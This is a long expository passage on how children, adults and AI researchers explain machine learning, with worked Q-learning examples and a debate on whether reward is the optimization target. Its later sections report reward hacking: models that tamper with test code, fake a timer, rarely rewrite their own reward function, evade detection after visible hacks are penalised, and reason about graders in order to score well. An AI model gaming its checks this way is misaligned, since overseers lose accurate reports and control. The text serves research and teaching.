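- **Inductive** (38 children): AI finds patterns in data. A sixth grader wrote, "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn".
- **Deductive** (34 children): AI applies rules or information that it already has. One fourth grader reasoned, "If the people who program it can, AI can do it too."

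Inherent answers were common among the younger children, but none of the 21 seventh and eighth graders gave one, and by seventh grade inductive answers were the most common. The link between grade and type of answer was statistically significant, while the kinds of AI that children had used made no clear difference. As with adults, there is little sign that using AI teaches people how it reasons. The older children may have learned about data in lessons, and children who choose to visit a booth at a science event probably know more about computers than most.

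"Because they are robots" resembles essentialist thinking about animals, because it explains an ability by the kind of thing that has it and leaves no room for a process that produced it. This suggests that essentialism may apply to AI more than one would expect of a theory about animals. The evidence is weak, though, because the children were asked whether AI could solve a puzzle, and "it's really smart" is a natural answer.

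The 32% of children who gave deductive answers can't be directly compared with the 33% of adults who chose programmers' rules, because Dangol and colleagues also counted an answer as deductive when a child thought that AI needed good instructions from the user or would find similar puzzles online. Only some of the 34 children traced the ability to a programmer. The researchers think these children were probably drawing on what they knew of ordinary programming, in which a computer follows steps that a person wrote.

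### What a choice between ready-made answers can show

A child quoted in *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026) explained, "Somebody made AI and taught AI how to work." This is a reasonable summary of how companies make chatbots, but the Searchlight survey would have made the child choose between programmers who write rules and a system that reads. Many adults may also believe that both happened. The word "programmed" doesn't show which one a person means. In the puzzle study, one child wrote that "AI is programmed to recognize patterns in data", which counted as an inductive answer, and another wrote that it is "programmed with knowledge", which counted as deductive.

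Ready-made answers can also make people look surer than they are. In the Searchlight question about how AI answers, the four choices add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as not knowing. If 30% of respondents had no idea how AI learned to write and their guesses were spread evenly over the three main answers, each answer would gain 10 points. The share who really believed the answer about programmers' rules would then be 23%, not 33%.

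Two surveys in Germany suggest that guessing on this scale is plausible. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in 2022 and another 1,000 in 2023. Participants rated how likely each of several descriptions of AI writing was, from "not at all" to "for certain". A large share answered "perhaps", and few chose either end of the scale. In 2023, participants rated the statement that AI calculates the most probable next word about as likely as most of the other descriptions. The exception was the idea that AI writes independently, which they rated least likely.

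When the German participants rated statements about where the content of AI texts comes from, the one they rated highest in 2023 was that developers had trained the AI with certain content, "which it then draws on". Someone who thinks the AI looks things up in a database could also agree with that statement, so people who recognise the word "training" may still imagine a store of content.

A third of Americans chose programmers' rules. Experience with ordinary software seems to explain this better than a default belief in design, although the answer fits both. Beginning programmers described a structure from their own course, older adults leaned towards the method used in older software, and the most common mistake about how AI answers was that it looks answers up, a belief that doesn't require a designer's purpose. Experience with software does less to explain why more than a third of people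 say their assistant has intentions.

The survey also doesn't show whether people see purposes in what AI does, because its answer options describe methods, not reasons. Someone could know that a chatbot learned from text and still assume that its maker intended every habit it picked up. Someone else could choose the answer about programmers' rules and still accept that those rules had results nobody wanted.

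People's explanations may also change with a little experience of training a model. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 13% of Finnish students at first attributed a language model's mistakes to its training data, and 38% did after training a small model themselves.

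## What people infer when they watch or run machine learning

Most people who answer surveys about AI have never seen a model learn. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed people videos of reinforcement learning and asked what they thought was happening. These viewers could only watch, whereas in most earlier studies people also taught the learner. A teacher's feedback changes what the learner does next, so it was hard to separate what people understood from what they had caused.

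The first study had nine participants, five of them students who had encountered reinforcement learning before. They thought aloud while watching an elf-like character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. About half of their 264 statements fitted four themes: how the character made decisions (50 statements), what it knew (36), what its goals were (23) and how it learned (18). One participant said it had "memorized" which tiles to avoid, and another said it was "just trying out different moves".

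People mentioned goals less often than decisions or knowledge, even though the interview encouraged them to describe a mind. The character looked human, and the researchers asked what was going on in its brain. The second study, with 34 people online, used plainer robots and wording. In one task, a cone-shaped robot had to clean two patches of dirt and leave a room without breaking any vases. In the other, a robot arm had to push a box of medicine across a table to within a patient's reach.

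Each participant saw an early, a middle and a late clip of each robot's training. After every clip, they estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned, then answered an open question on each of the four themes. Four questions on each of six clips produced 816 answers, but from only 34 people, about three-quarters of them men.

Participants' estimates of progress rose over time for both robots. At first they thought the cleaning robot was learning faster, and later they thought the arm was, which matched the rewards the robots were earning. When they explained how the robots learned, they mentioned trial and error, feedback and sometimes reasoning. One thought the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants", though its algorithm has no such step. Only eight statements explicitly described a machine learning mechanism, even though everyone had just read an introduction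 to reinforcement learning.

These answers are a poor test of the prediction that people will name purposes and seldom mention what the training rewarded. Participants readily named goals when asked on the form what goals the robot had. They also talked about feedback, but the researchers had told them about the rewards beforehand.

### Goals that the reward did not contain

People named some goals that were not in the training objective. In the first study, one participant inferred that the character wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", though nothing in its reward measured safety. In the second, a participant thought the arm was trying to "safely place it across the table for the patient". The arm's reward depended on the distances between its hand, the box and the target, with a bonus of 1,000 when the box touched the target, so a gentle push would have scored the same as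 a rough one that moved the box along the same path.

The participants seem to have worked out what a sensible designer would want and then assumed the robot wanted it too. This often predicts behaviour well. The character on the lake learned to avoid holes because falling into one ended the attempt before it could earn anything. Expecting it to act "safely" would mislead people only where a danger didn't reduce its reward, such as ice that cracked after the character had crossed it. The researchers' story about a patient may also have made people think of safety.

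People mention the training objective more often when they can see it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants watched an agent play a strategy game with different kinds of explanation on the screen. Of the 46 who said the agent was driven to maximise its score, 36 had seen a display of its rewards. So people may leave the objective out of their explanations partly because a robot's movements don't reveal it.

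### Learning while still failing

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, reexamined the answers from the second study for mistakes that could mislead a teacher. Observers often mistook exploration for randomness or a failure to learn ("The robot is not learning here at all"). They also overlooked gradual improvement, and some thought the robot had the wrong priorities, such as caring so much about avoiding furniture that it got stuck.

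A robot can learn a good deal while it keeps failing. The cleaning robot used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one number for every possible move from every cell of the floor. Each number estimates how much reward will follow that move. After a move, the robot updates the number like this:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next cell − old estimate)

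Here α is the step size, and γ, the discount rate, makes later rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the error in the old estimate. In a simulation that reproduced the cleaning task, Hilpert and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.95, with a reward of −1 for breaking a vase and +1 for reaching the exit.

Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the robot hits a vase. The estimate for that move drops to −0.1, which is enough to make the robot choose another move the next time it is in that cell. But the table has separate entries for approaching the vase from each of its four sides. With two dirt patches, it also has a separate set of entries for each of the four combinations of patches already cleaned. The robot could therefore break the same vase 16 times and learn something new each time, while anyone watching would see it repeat the same mistake.

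Success also takes time to affect the robot's earlier moves. When the robot first reaches the exit, only the estimate for its last move rises, to 0.1. On the next visit by the same route, the estimate for the second-to-last move rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. The exit's reward spreads back one move per visit, so a robot that starts 14 moves away has to finish 14 times before this reward affects its first move.

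In the simulation, the largest updates came in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot began to collect rewards more often. A robot that has learned the route will still make mistakes if it keeps exploring. The simulated robot chose one move in ten at random, and at that rate about 77% of 14-move attempts would include at least one random choice.

However, some of the comments that Hilpert and colleagues quote aren't clearly mistakes. Early in training, a Q-learning robot does choose its moves largely at random, and "An accidental movement reached the goal" is a fair account of a first success. Another participant said that the robot was "just kinda doing stuff until something works", which describes trial and error fairly well. The mistake is to conclude that random moves can't be part of learning. People who call natural selection pure chance make much the same mistake.

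The videos also made gradual progress hard to see. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 attempts, and the researchers recorded it once every 500, so the video showed only about 20. One participant complained that the robot's knowledge "vanishes" when it made an error on its third attempt. If this was the cleaning robot, it had practised about a thousand times between the first and third attempts shown.

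People generally find it easier to judge how good a learner is than how much it has improved. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had 37 people train a virtual dog whose progress was programmed in advance. The average correlation between people's ratings and the truth was 0.95 for the dog's ability, but 0.44 for its improvement from one day to the next. This could explain why Hilpert's participants gave sensible estimates of overall progress even though some missed the small steps that produced it.

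Hilpert and colleagues suggest that robots should display the size of their recent updates as an "Aha!" signal, but they have not yet tested whether this helps people. A large update changes an estimate a lot but does not necessarily make it more accurate. In the earlier gradient descent example, a step size of 1.1 produced large updates that increased the error.

### One pit and two explanations

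Someone who sees a robot go to the same place every time will probably say it wants to be there. Even if this describes the robot's behaviour well, it doesn't explain how training produced it. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool in which two agents behave alike for opposite reasons.

The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal, in the opposite corner, is eight moves away and gives a reward of +10. Two pits are only four moves away and normally give −10. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the attempt, and every other move gives −0.1. A student then changes the reward for a pit to +5 or +20. At both settings, Jueng trained ten agents, and all ten learned to head for a pit.

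With a discount rate of 0.95, the value of each route from the start is:

- Goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38
- Pit worth 5: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 4.00
- Pit worth 20: 20 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 16.86

The pit is the better choice only when its reward exceeds about 7.77. When the pit is worth 20, going there is the best thing the agent can do under its reward, so the training worked but the objective was wrong. When the pit is worth 5, the goal is still the better choice, but the agent hasn't learned this. The pit is closer and ends the attempt, so the agents never reached the goal in training.

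More exploration should eventually lead the first agent to the goal, but it would only confirm the second agent's choice. Changing the pit's reward back to −10 would probably fix both, so a successful fix wouldn't show what had gone wrong. Jueng solves this by calculating the best possible behaviour and comparing the agent's with it. This is easy for 25 cells, but nobody can do it for a chatbot.

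Experts can misread such behaviour too. Jueng admits to initially mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that its designer didn't intend. The tool has not yet had a classroom trial, so it is unclear whether the example helps students avoid the same mistake.

### Rewards that people mean as messages

People who give the rewards themselves often expect the learner to understand what the rewards are for. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping in the garden. Participants saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding and praise in between.

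Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a dog could exploit by going in circles. For instance, a dog praised for stepping along the path in either direction can walk back and forth collecting praise and never enter the house. Even a six-step loop through the garden gave the dog an average total reward of +1.20.

Participants in later experiments trained a learner over ten rounds and could see how it responded. Some learners tried to collect as much reward as possible, while others treated each reward as a hint about which move the teacher thought was right. People could teach the whole task to the learners that took hints. The reward-maximising learners learned to stay on the path, but they often stayed there instead of going in. Their teachers did not cut the rewards for walking along the path in response. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child.

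These teachers seem to have assumed that the learner could work out their goal from the rewards. A reward-maximising learner learns only from the rewards, so if they don't match the teacher's goal, its behaviour can differ from what the teacher wanted. But the participants thought they were training a dog or a child, and nobody told them how the learner worked. A real child usually does take praise for a step in the right direction as a hint about the goal. The experiments therefore show a habit people have when teaching, rather than a considered belief about AI.

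The habit does less harm with some learners. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) reports that people taught Q-learning agents fairly well when the agents had a large step size and a small discount rate. An agent with a discount rate of zero ignores all future rewards, so it gains nothing by going back to collect the same praise. At each point it picks the move that has earned the most praise, which is roughly what these teachers expect.

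Teachers may also get better results without understanding the learner any better. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked 150 people to teach a simulated robot the ideas it needed for a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time. The robot learned only from the tokens' features, such as all three being blue or all having different shapes. Participants also wrote down what they were trying to teach, but the robot couldn't read this. If someone wrote that the lesson was about large tokens but showed three small ones, the robot would learn "small".

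A third of the participants got feedback that compared what they had meant to teach with what the robot had learned. They taught it an average of 10.5 of the 13 ideas, compared with 9.5 for people who were told only whether the robot had learned something and 8.9 for people who got neither kind of feedback. The difference between the first two groups was barely significant in a one-sided test. The first group did not feel that they understood the robot better. When asked whether they had a correct idea of how it learned, they gave an average rating of 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups.

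#### Wanting to reprogram the robot

After each clip, Hilpert's 34 online participants also said how they would help the robot learn. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed these 204 answers. Many suggestions would suit a human pupil or a dog, such as praising good moves, correcting bad ones or demonstrating the task. Others involved rebuilding the robot or telling it facts. Participants wanted to add sensors, supply a map of the room or "Give it a goal", and one wrote that "the robot needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes".

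Both robots already had a reward and were learning from their mistakes. These participants may have thought that learning had to be written into the robot as a set of instructions, much as many survey respondents think that programmers write a chatbot's rules. This gives only weak support to the prediction that people will imagine someone directing the individual changes in training, because the question asked participants how they would help and so put them in charge. Some of their ideas were also good engineering, such as one person's proposal to start with fewer vases, which would make the task easier to learn.

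### Training a model oneself

People who run the training themselves don't necessarily talk about rewards. In *ARtonomous* (2022), 15 middle school students trained virtual robots by reinforcement learning. When they described how they had used the method, 13 said they had trained a robot to navigate, but only three mentioned things like rewards, penalties or improvement through training. Yet ten mentioned a reward or penalty when they made up a new example of reinforcement learning. Someone who leaves rewards out of a description may still know that they matter, which is a reason for caution about all the open answers in these studies.

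The Finnish students mentioned earlier, who trained their own language models, were in their first year of university and taking an introductory computing course. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, by Nicolas Pope and Matti Tedre, describes the exercise. Each student chose some text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and used it to train a small language model in a web browser. Within minutes, the model's output went from random characters to fairly coherent text. Students could change the text, the size of the model or the length of training and see what difference it made.

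Before and after the exercise, 162 students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%, while mentions of misconceptions, such as that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. The statistical test treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different people, but a rise this large would also be statistically significant in a test designed for repeated answers from the same people.

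The exercise had no control group, unlike the German trial of evolution lessons. Some answers could have changed because students answered the same question twice or read about language models during the week. Students also had to write about how and why their model's behaviour changed, which may have helped as much as the training. The course had not yet covered machine learning, so its lectures are unlikely to have changed the answers.

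Students may also have taken some of their answers from the software. It shows whether the chosen text is large enough for the model, and students often wrote afterwards that a model's training data was too small. They may have understood why this matters or repeated what they had seen on the screen. Most of the 162 still didn't mention training data.

When a model that a student has trained for a few minutes produces nonsense, the cause is often too little text or too little training. That explanation may be wrong for a commercial chatbot, which has trained on far more text and then on rewards as well. The reward was the main cause of ChatGPT's goblins, for example, and a student who had learned to blame the data would have missed it.

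## How AI researchers describe training, reward and goals

People who train models professionally also explain model behavior in terms of wants. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a common failure with mathematics problems. The developer gives the model a small reward for putting its answer in a box and a larger one for getting the answer right. If the problems are too hard, the model can earn only the reward for boxing, and "that is the one the model will chase". The model soon boxes every answer but still gets them wrong.

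We can describe the same events without saying that the model wants anything. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem. All are wrong, but three are boxed and score 0.2 each, while the other five score 0. The average is 0.075, so the boxed answers are 0.125 above it and the others are 0.075 below. The update makes boxed answers more likely. Eventually all eight answers are boxed and score 0.2, so none is above average and the model stops changing.

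The second description takes longer, and an engineer in a hurry loses little by saying "chase", but the two descriptions lead to different predictions. A model that was seeking reward would have good reason to move on from the easy points to the larger ones. In the calculation, it stays where it is, because eight wrong answers with the same score provide no signal for the update. Verma reports a run on a harder task in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because no attempt succeeded.

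Verma uses "chase" as shorthand, and clearly understands how reinforcement learning works. The book explains that it "can only amplify what the model already does sometimes", and recommends multiplying the boxing reward by correctness instead of adding the two, so that a boxed wrong answer gets no more reward than an unboxed one.

The shorthand is also harmless in Verma's account of a model that looked up documents to answer questions. Its reward added points for a correct answer and for using the documents, and took points off for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly right answers on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma says the model had learned to collect the points for good research habits without doing the harder work of being right. In causal terms,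 a wrong answer could still score well if the model had used the documents and incurred few search penalties.

Verma suspected that a length limit was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again. Verma then changed the reward to multiply the points for research habits by a number that depended on how well the answer matched the correct one: 0 for no match, 0.31 for a half match and 0.73 for a full match. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The fix is the same whether we say that the model was cheating or that the reward gave points for wrong answers.

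### Reward as a way of changing the model

Word choice matters more when researchers try to predict what future models will pursue. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that prominent colleagues seemed to treat it as true by definition that a model trained on reward would try to get as much reward as possible. He restates and revises his case in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*.

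According to Turner, reward sets the size and direction of each change to the weights, and so strengthens whatever in the model led to the reward. He compares this to chiselling. When a cleaning robot earns reward for putting rubbish in the bin, the updates strengthen whatever it was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. They strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot had such thoughts and they helped. A robot that ended up caring about tidy rooms would earn as much reward as one that cared about reward itself, so the training objective doesn't determine which goal the robot learns.

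Sam Ringer's 2022 post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes a similar argument using dogs. In the usual comparison, a dog sits because it likes biscuits and has learned that sitting brings them. Ringer prefers one in which a trainer asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, but "No dog ever gets given a biscuit." In basic reinforcement learning, the model is likewise never given its score, which is only used to determine how the weights change.

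Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Ringer first thought that the agent had wanted the coin during training and then, for some reason, wanted to go right. The result is less mysterious if reward had been strengthening both "go to the coin" and "go right" all along, since the agent got the same reward for either.

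Comparing training to breeding can also mislead, because it suggests a population of models, when training usually changes a single network. The comparison to rewarding a dog with biscuits can explain CoinRun too. If a dog gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the answer to a sum, and the answer is always six, it may learn only to put its paw on six. In both cases, two different goals would have earned the same reward during training, and either metaphor can express that.

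The phrase "training selects for X" can mean either that a model with X would score well or that training is likely to produce such a model. The first can be true without the second, because gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps. It may not reach a model that would score very well if all the models with similar weights score badly.

In some methods, the reward does reach the model. Many systems have a part that learns to predict reward, and it often shares weights with the part that chooses actions. Some systems use these predictions to plan ahead, and a few take a desired level of reward as an input. Turner's argument was about policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's argument against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

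### Whether capable models might pursue reward anyway

A model doesn't have to pursue reward, but it might come to do so. Suppose that in 98 of 100 training tasks a model can earn the reward only by doing the job, and in the other two only by fooling a faulty checker. A model that always tries to do the job earns 98 rewards, while one that understands the checkers and aims at reward earns all 100. The updates therefore push towards the second model, and they push harder when more checkers are faulty.

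But a third model would also score 100. It does the job and has picked up two narrow habits that happen to fool those two checkers. Researchers couldn't distinguish it from the reward-seeker by their scores, although the two could behave very differently with a new checker.

Some researchers expect powerful AI systems to seek reward, some expect them to have a patchwork of habits, and others expect them to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris observe that all three hypotheses can be justified in the same way, because a model of any of these kinds could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models with nearly identical behaviour in training could act in radically different ways once in use. It also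 acknowledges that the account leaves out an important possibility, that a model might change its aims by reflecting on them.

So researchers need some further reason to favour one hypothesis. A comment on *Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* suggests a reason to favour reward-seeking. Thinking about how to earn reward could help in every task, while a habit that fools one checker helps only with that checker, so training on many different tasks might strengthen reward-seeking most. This depends on whether what the model learns in one task carries over to others.

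Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the reasons reward-seeking is plausible also make some similar aims plausible. Redwood Research's later post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, explains that a model might, for example, care about how strongly training reinforces each action instead of the total reward for a whole attempt. That post describes itself as speculation, much of which may be wrong.

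Turner has moved some way towards these views. He had argued that a model was unlikely to learn to seek reward early in training, when it would have no concept of reward. He now thinks this argument overlooked pretraining, because a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward could therefore be present from the start of reinforcement learning, which could strengthen them. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward-seeker unless someone is trying to make one.

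Turner's main evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude. Its researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that tampering was rare in that experiment, but weaker evidence about whether a model might leave the reward function alone and still choose whatever it expects a grader to like. A better test would make the model choose between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. Turner grants that nobody yet has a reliable way to find out why a model acted as it did.

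A reader who replied to Turner takes a position in between. On this view, OpenAI's model o3 wanted to "solve the task", but its idea of the task was closer to what had earned reward than to what people meant. Tampering with the code that tests a program could therefore count as solving the task. Such a model wouldn't care about reward as a number, but it might cause much the same trouble as one that did.

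### The claim that any goal can be a reward

Some of the wording in this dispute comes from the foundations of reinforcement learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time.

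This claim is about how to express a designer's goal, not what a model will learn. Someone could believe that every goal has a matching reward and still expect a model trained on such a reward to learn something else, as the agent in CoinRun did.

The hypothesis also holds only under certain conditions. Abel and colleagues report that Bowling and colleagues (2023) identified these conditions for a natural reading of "goal" as a ranking of possible outcomes. A reward of the usual kind can express the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns timing.

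One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for every pair of outcomes, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice have no common scale, and a person may have no way to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. But rewards are numbers, so a designer who writes a reward function has to rank such outcomes or treat them as equal, whether or not there is a right answer.

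Another axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. People often violate it. Many would take a million dollars for certain over a gamble that might pay five million but carries a 1% risk of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Maximizing the expected total of a reward can't capture this special preference for certainty, which a designer may want a cautious machine to have.

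Abel and colleagues don't reject the hypothesis, which they credit with guiding much successful research. They want researchers to remember what it assumes and to consider other ways of stating goals. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx departs further from it by treating reward as evidence about what is valuable, not as the thing to maximise. Someone who wants a doughnut, for example, may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward.

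Abel and colleagues also quote the standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes a reinforcement learning agent as constantly trying to get more reward. This is a fair summary of what the updates are for if "agent" means the whole learning system, including the rule that changes the weights. If "agent" means the trained model, the description is a prediction about what goal the model has learned, and it may well be false. Some of the disagreement over whether reward is the target comes from switching between these two meanings.

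### The argument from human evolution

Many AI safety researchers have used natural selection to argue that training can't be relied on to produce the goal it rewards. The measure in their argument is inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an individual spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. The argument goes:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
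2. Humans don't pursue genetic fitness. Many use contraception, for example.
3. So a process that optimises for one thing can produce minds that pursue another.
4. Training optimises AI models for an objective.
5. So a trained model may pursue something other than its training objective.

A stronger version of the argument is that capable models will depart drastically from the objective. In either version, the model is the opposite of a reward-seeker, which would follow the objective too closely.

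The first premise is imprecise. In England, selection favoured pale peppered moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the trees, and then pale ones again as the air cleared. One might conclude that selection never had a fixed aim, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at the time. If a collector bred moths for paleness, the pale ones would have the highest fitness by definition, but nobody would say the collector was breeding for fitness. On this view, selection gave humans particular traits, such as caring for their children, and humans still have them.

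The collector's moths are a special case, though, because the collector picks the colour and fitness follows from that choice. In the wild, the colour that spreads is the one that helps moths survive and breed, which explains both the darkening and the return to pale. Fitness is therefore a better candidate for the target than any one colour. It is still only a rough target, since selection can lower a population's average fitness, as it did with the tall trees.

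Critics of the second premise reply that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Some foraging societies practised infanticide when they couldn't support another child. Most people still want children, and in one 2022 study, 22% of those asked neither had children nor wanted any. So perhaps selection gave humans several desires whose balance has always depended on circumstances, and these desires still work as they did before modern contraception.

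That reply counts more against the stronger version than the weaker one. The weaker version requires only that old desires have different effects in new surroundings, so it can hold even if no desire has vanished or appeared. For example, people have a taste for sugar and fat because it helped them survive when food was scarce, but the same taste makes many of them ill now that food is plentiful.

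Steps 1 to 3 argue from one case, so they can show that a departure is possible, but not that it is likely. To show that it is likely, training would have to resemble human evolution in the relevant ways. Developers can keep an objective fixed, while the surroundings of a species keep changing. Developers also choose what a model encounters, which is why *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares them to breeders. Natural selection worked on brains that did much of their learning afterwards, whereas training changes the model's behaviour directly.

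These differences don't all make AI look safer. Early humans could hardly have pursued genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model does have a concept of reward, so literal reward-seeking is a more realistic outcome for a model than literal fitness-seeking was for people. Another reader who replied to Turner thought AI was as unlikely to care about literal reward as humans were to spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes. The same difference weakens this comparison, because early humans had no concept of DNA either.

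### Experiments on which goals training produces

The CoinRun experiment supports the weaker conclusion without relying on biology, and newer experiments have begun to show which unintended goals to expect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in a maze. The object, such as a red cross, had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other move. They saw only a picture of the maze.

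Brown and Young trained twelve agents, each on one kind of object. They then trained copies of each agent further on one of eight objects, which brought the total to 108 agents. They tested each agent by placing two objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first. Each agent ran through 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects, including some pairs with a colour and shapes that no agent had encountered.

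Nothing in training specified how the agents should choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young used each agent's choices in three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for that agent. They then used the difference between two objects' scores to predict which one the agent favoured in the remaining pairs, and were right 89.7% of the time.

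The agents usually kept a preference for the first object's colour or shape after the second stage of training. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew, and they learned less about the new feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour.

A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model shows how these effects arise. Each feature has a value that starts at 0, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the target's two features equally until they add up to 4, an arbitrary total.

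| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When training on black crosses begins, "cross" already has a value of 2, so "cross" and "black" together gain only 2 more. Each gains 1, which leaves "black" with half the value it would have had without the first stage. "Red" stays at 2 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. A red cross is now worth 5 and a black cross 4. An agent that meets both would choose the red one about 73% of the time, even though only black crosses earned reward in its latest training.

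The full model lets some features count for more than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses ten such values to predict the behaviour of networks with 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of its training.

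These results favour Turner's description over the idea that an agent pursues its current training objective. They also count against the idea that learned goals are arbitrary, because a simple model of the training history predicted the results fairly well. But the pictures contained no sign of the reward, so the experiment couldn't have produced an agent that deliberately sought it. The experiment also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one run per training sequence. The scores summarise the agents' choices and don't show that an agent had anything like a goal in mind.

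#### What "reward hacking" means

The usual definition of reward hacking doesn't mention purposes, even though the term suggests something done on purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gave the first formal definition in 2022. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results as measured by the true reward. An imperfect reward is safe from hacking only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that, on this kind of definition, nobody can diagnose hacking from the model alone, without also knowing which reward trained it and what the designers wanted.

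Researchers still tend to explain specification gaming with stories about people. DeepMind (2020) compared it to a pupil who copies homework instead of learning the material. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use the story of King Midas, in which a genie takes his wish for a golden touch literally and grants it. The story illustrates a badly chosen objective well, but it suggests a genie that understands the wish, whereas a training algorithm only follows differences in score.

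Turner blames much of the confusion over his argument on the term, which covers both finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program, and interfering with the reward itself. He thinks nearly all cases observed so far are of the first kind. The two can be hard to tell apart. When someone asked a model to make a program faster, it rewrote the timer to return zero, and readers of his post disagreed about which kind that was.

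#### Recent experiments on hacking

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect that Verma described. One model was trained to answer questions about charts and rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold and its accuracy 1.1-fold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who tried to stop a model from agreeing with everything by rewarding it for judging correctly whether statements were true. Afterwards it called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%. A model that had learned to disagree more readily would do this even without any wish to deceive.

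In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers trained models with a reward that was high both for the behaviour they wanted and for a known hack. Standard training produced frequent hacking. When they penalised the hacks they could detect, the trained models often used hacks that the researchers couldn't detect.

The penalty lowered the scores of visible hacks and left invisible ones among the best-scoring answers. This is enough to explain why the models produced invisible hacks, without assuming that they meant to hide anything, just as birds that eat green beetles can leave a mostly brown population without any beetle trying to hide. A model might also plan its concealment, but showing that would take other evidence, such as a record of its reasoning.

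*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them, then purposely do something unwanted to score well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) also reports that hacking has become worse and more sophisticated as companies have scaled up training. If a model figures out how its grader works and acts on that knowledge, "it was trying to get a high score" may correctly describe a learned goal.

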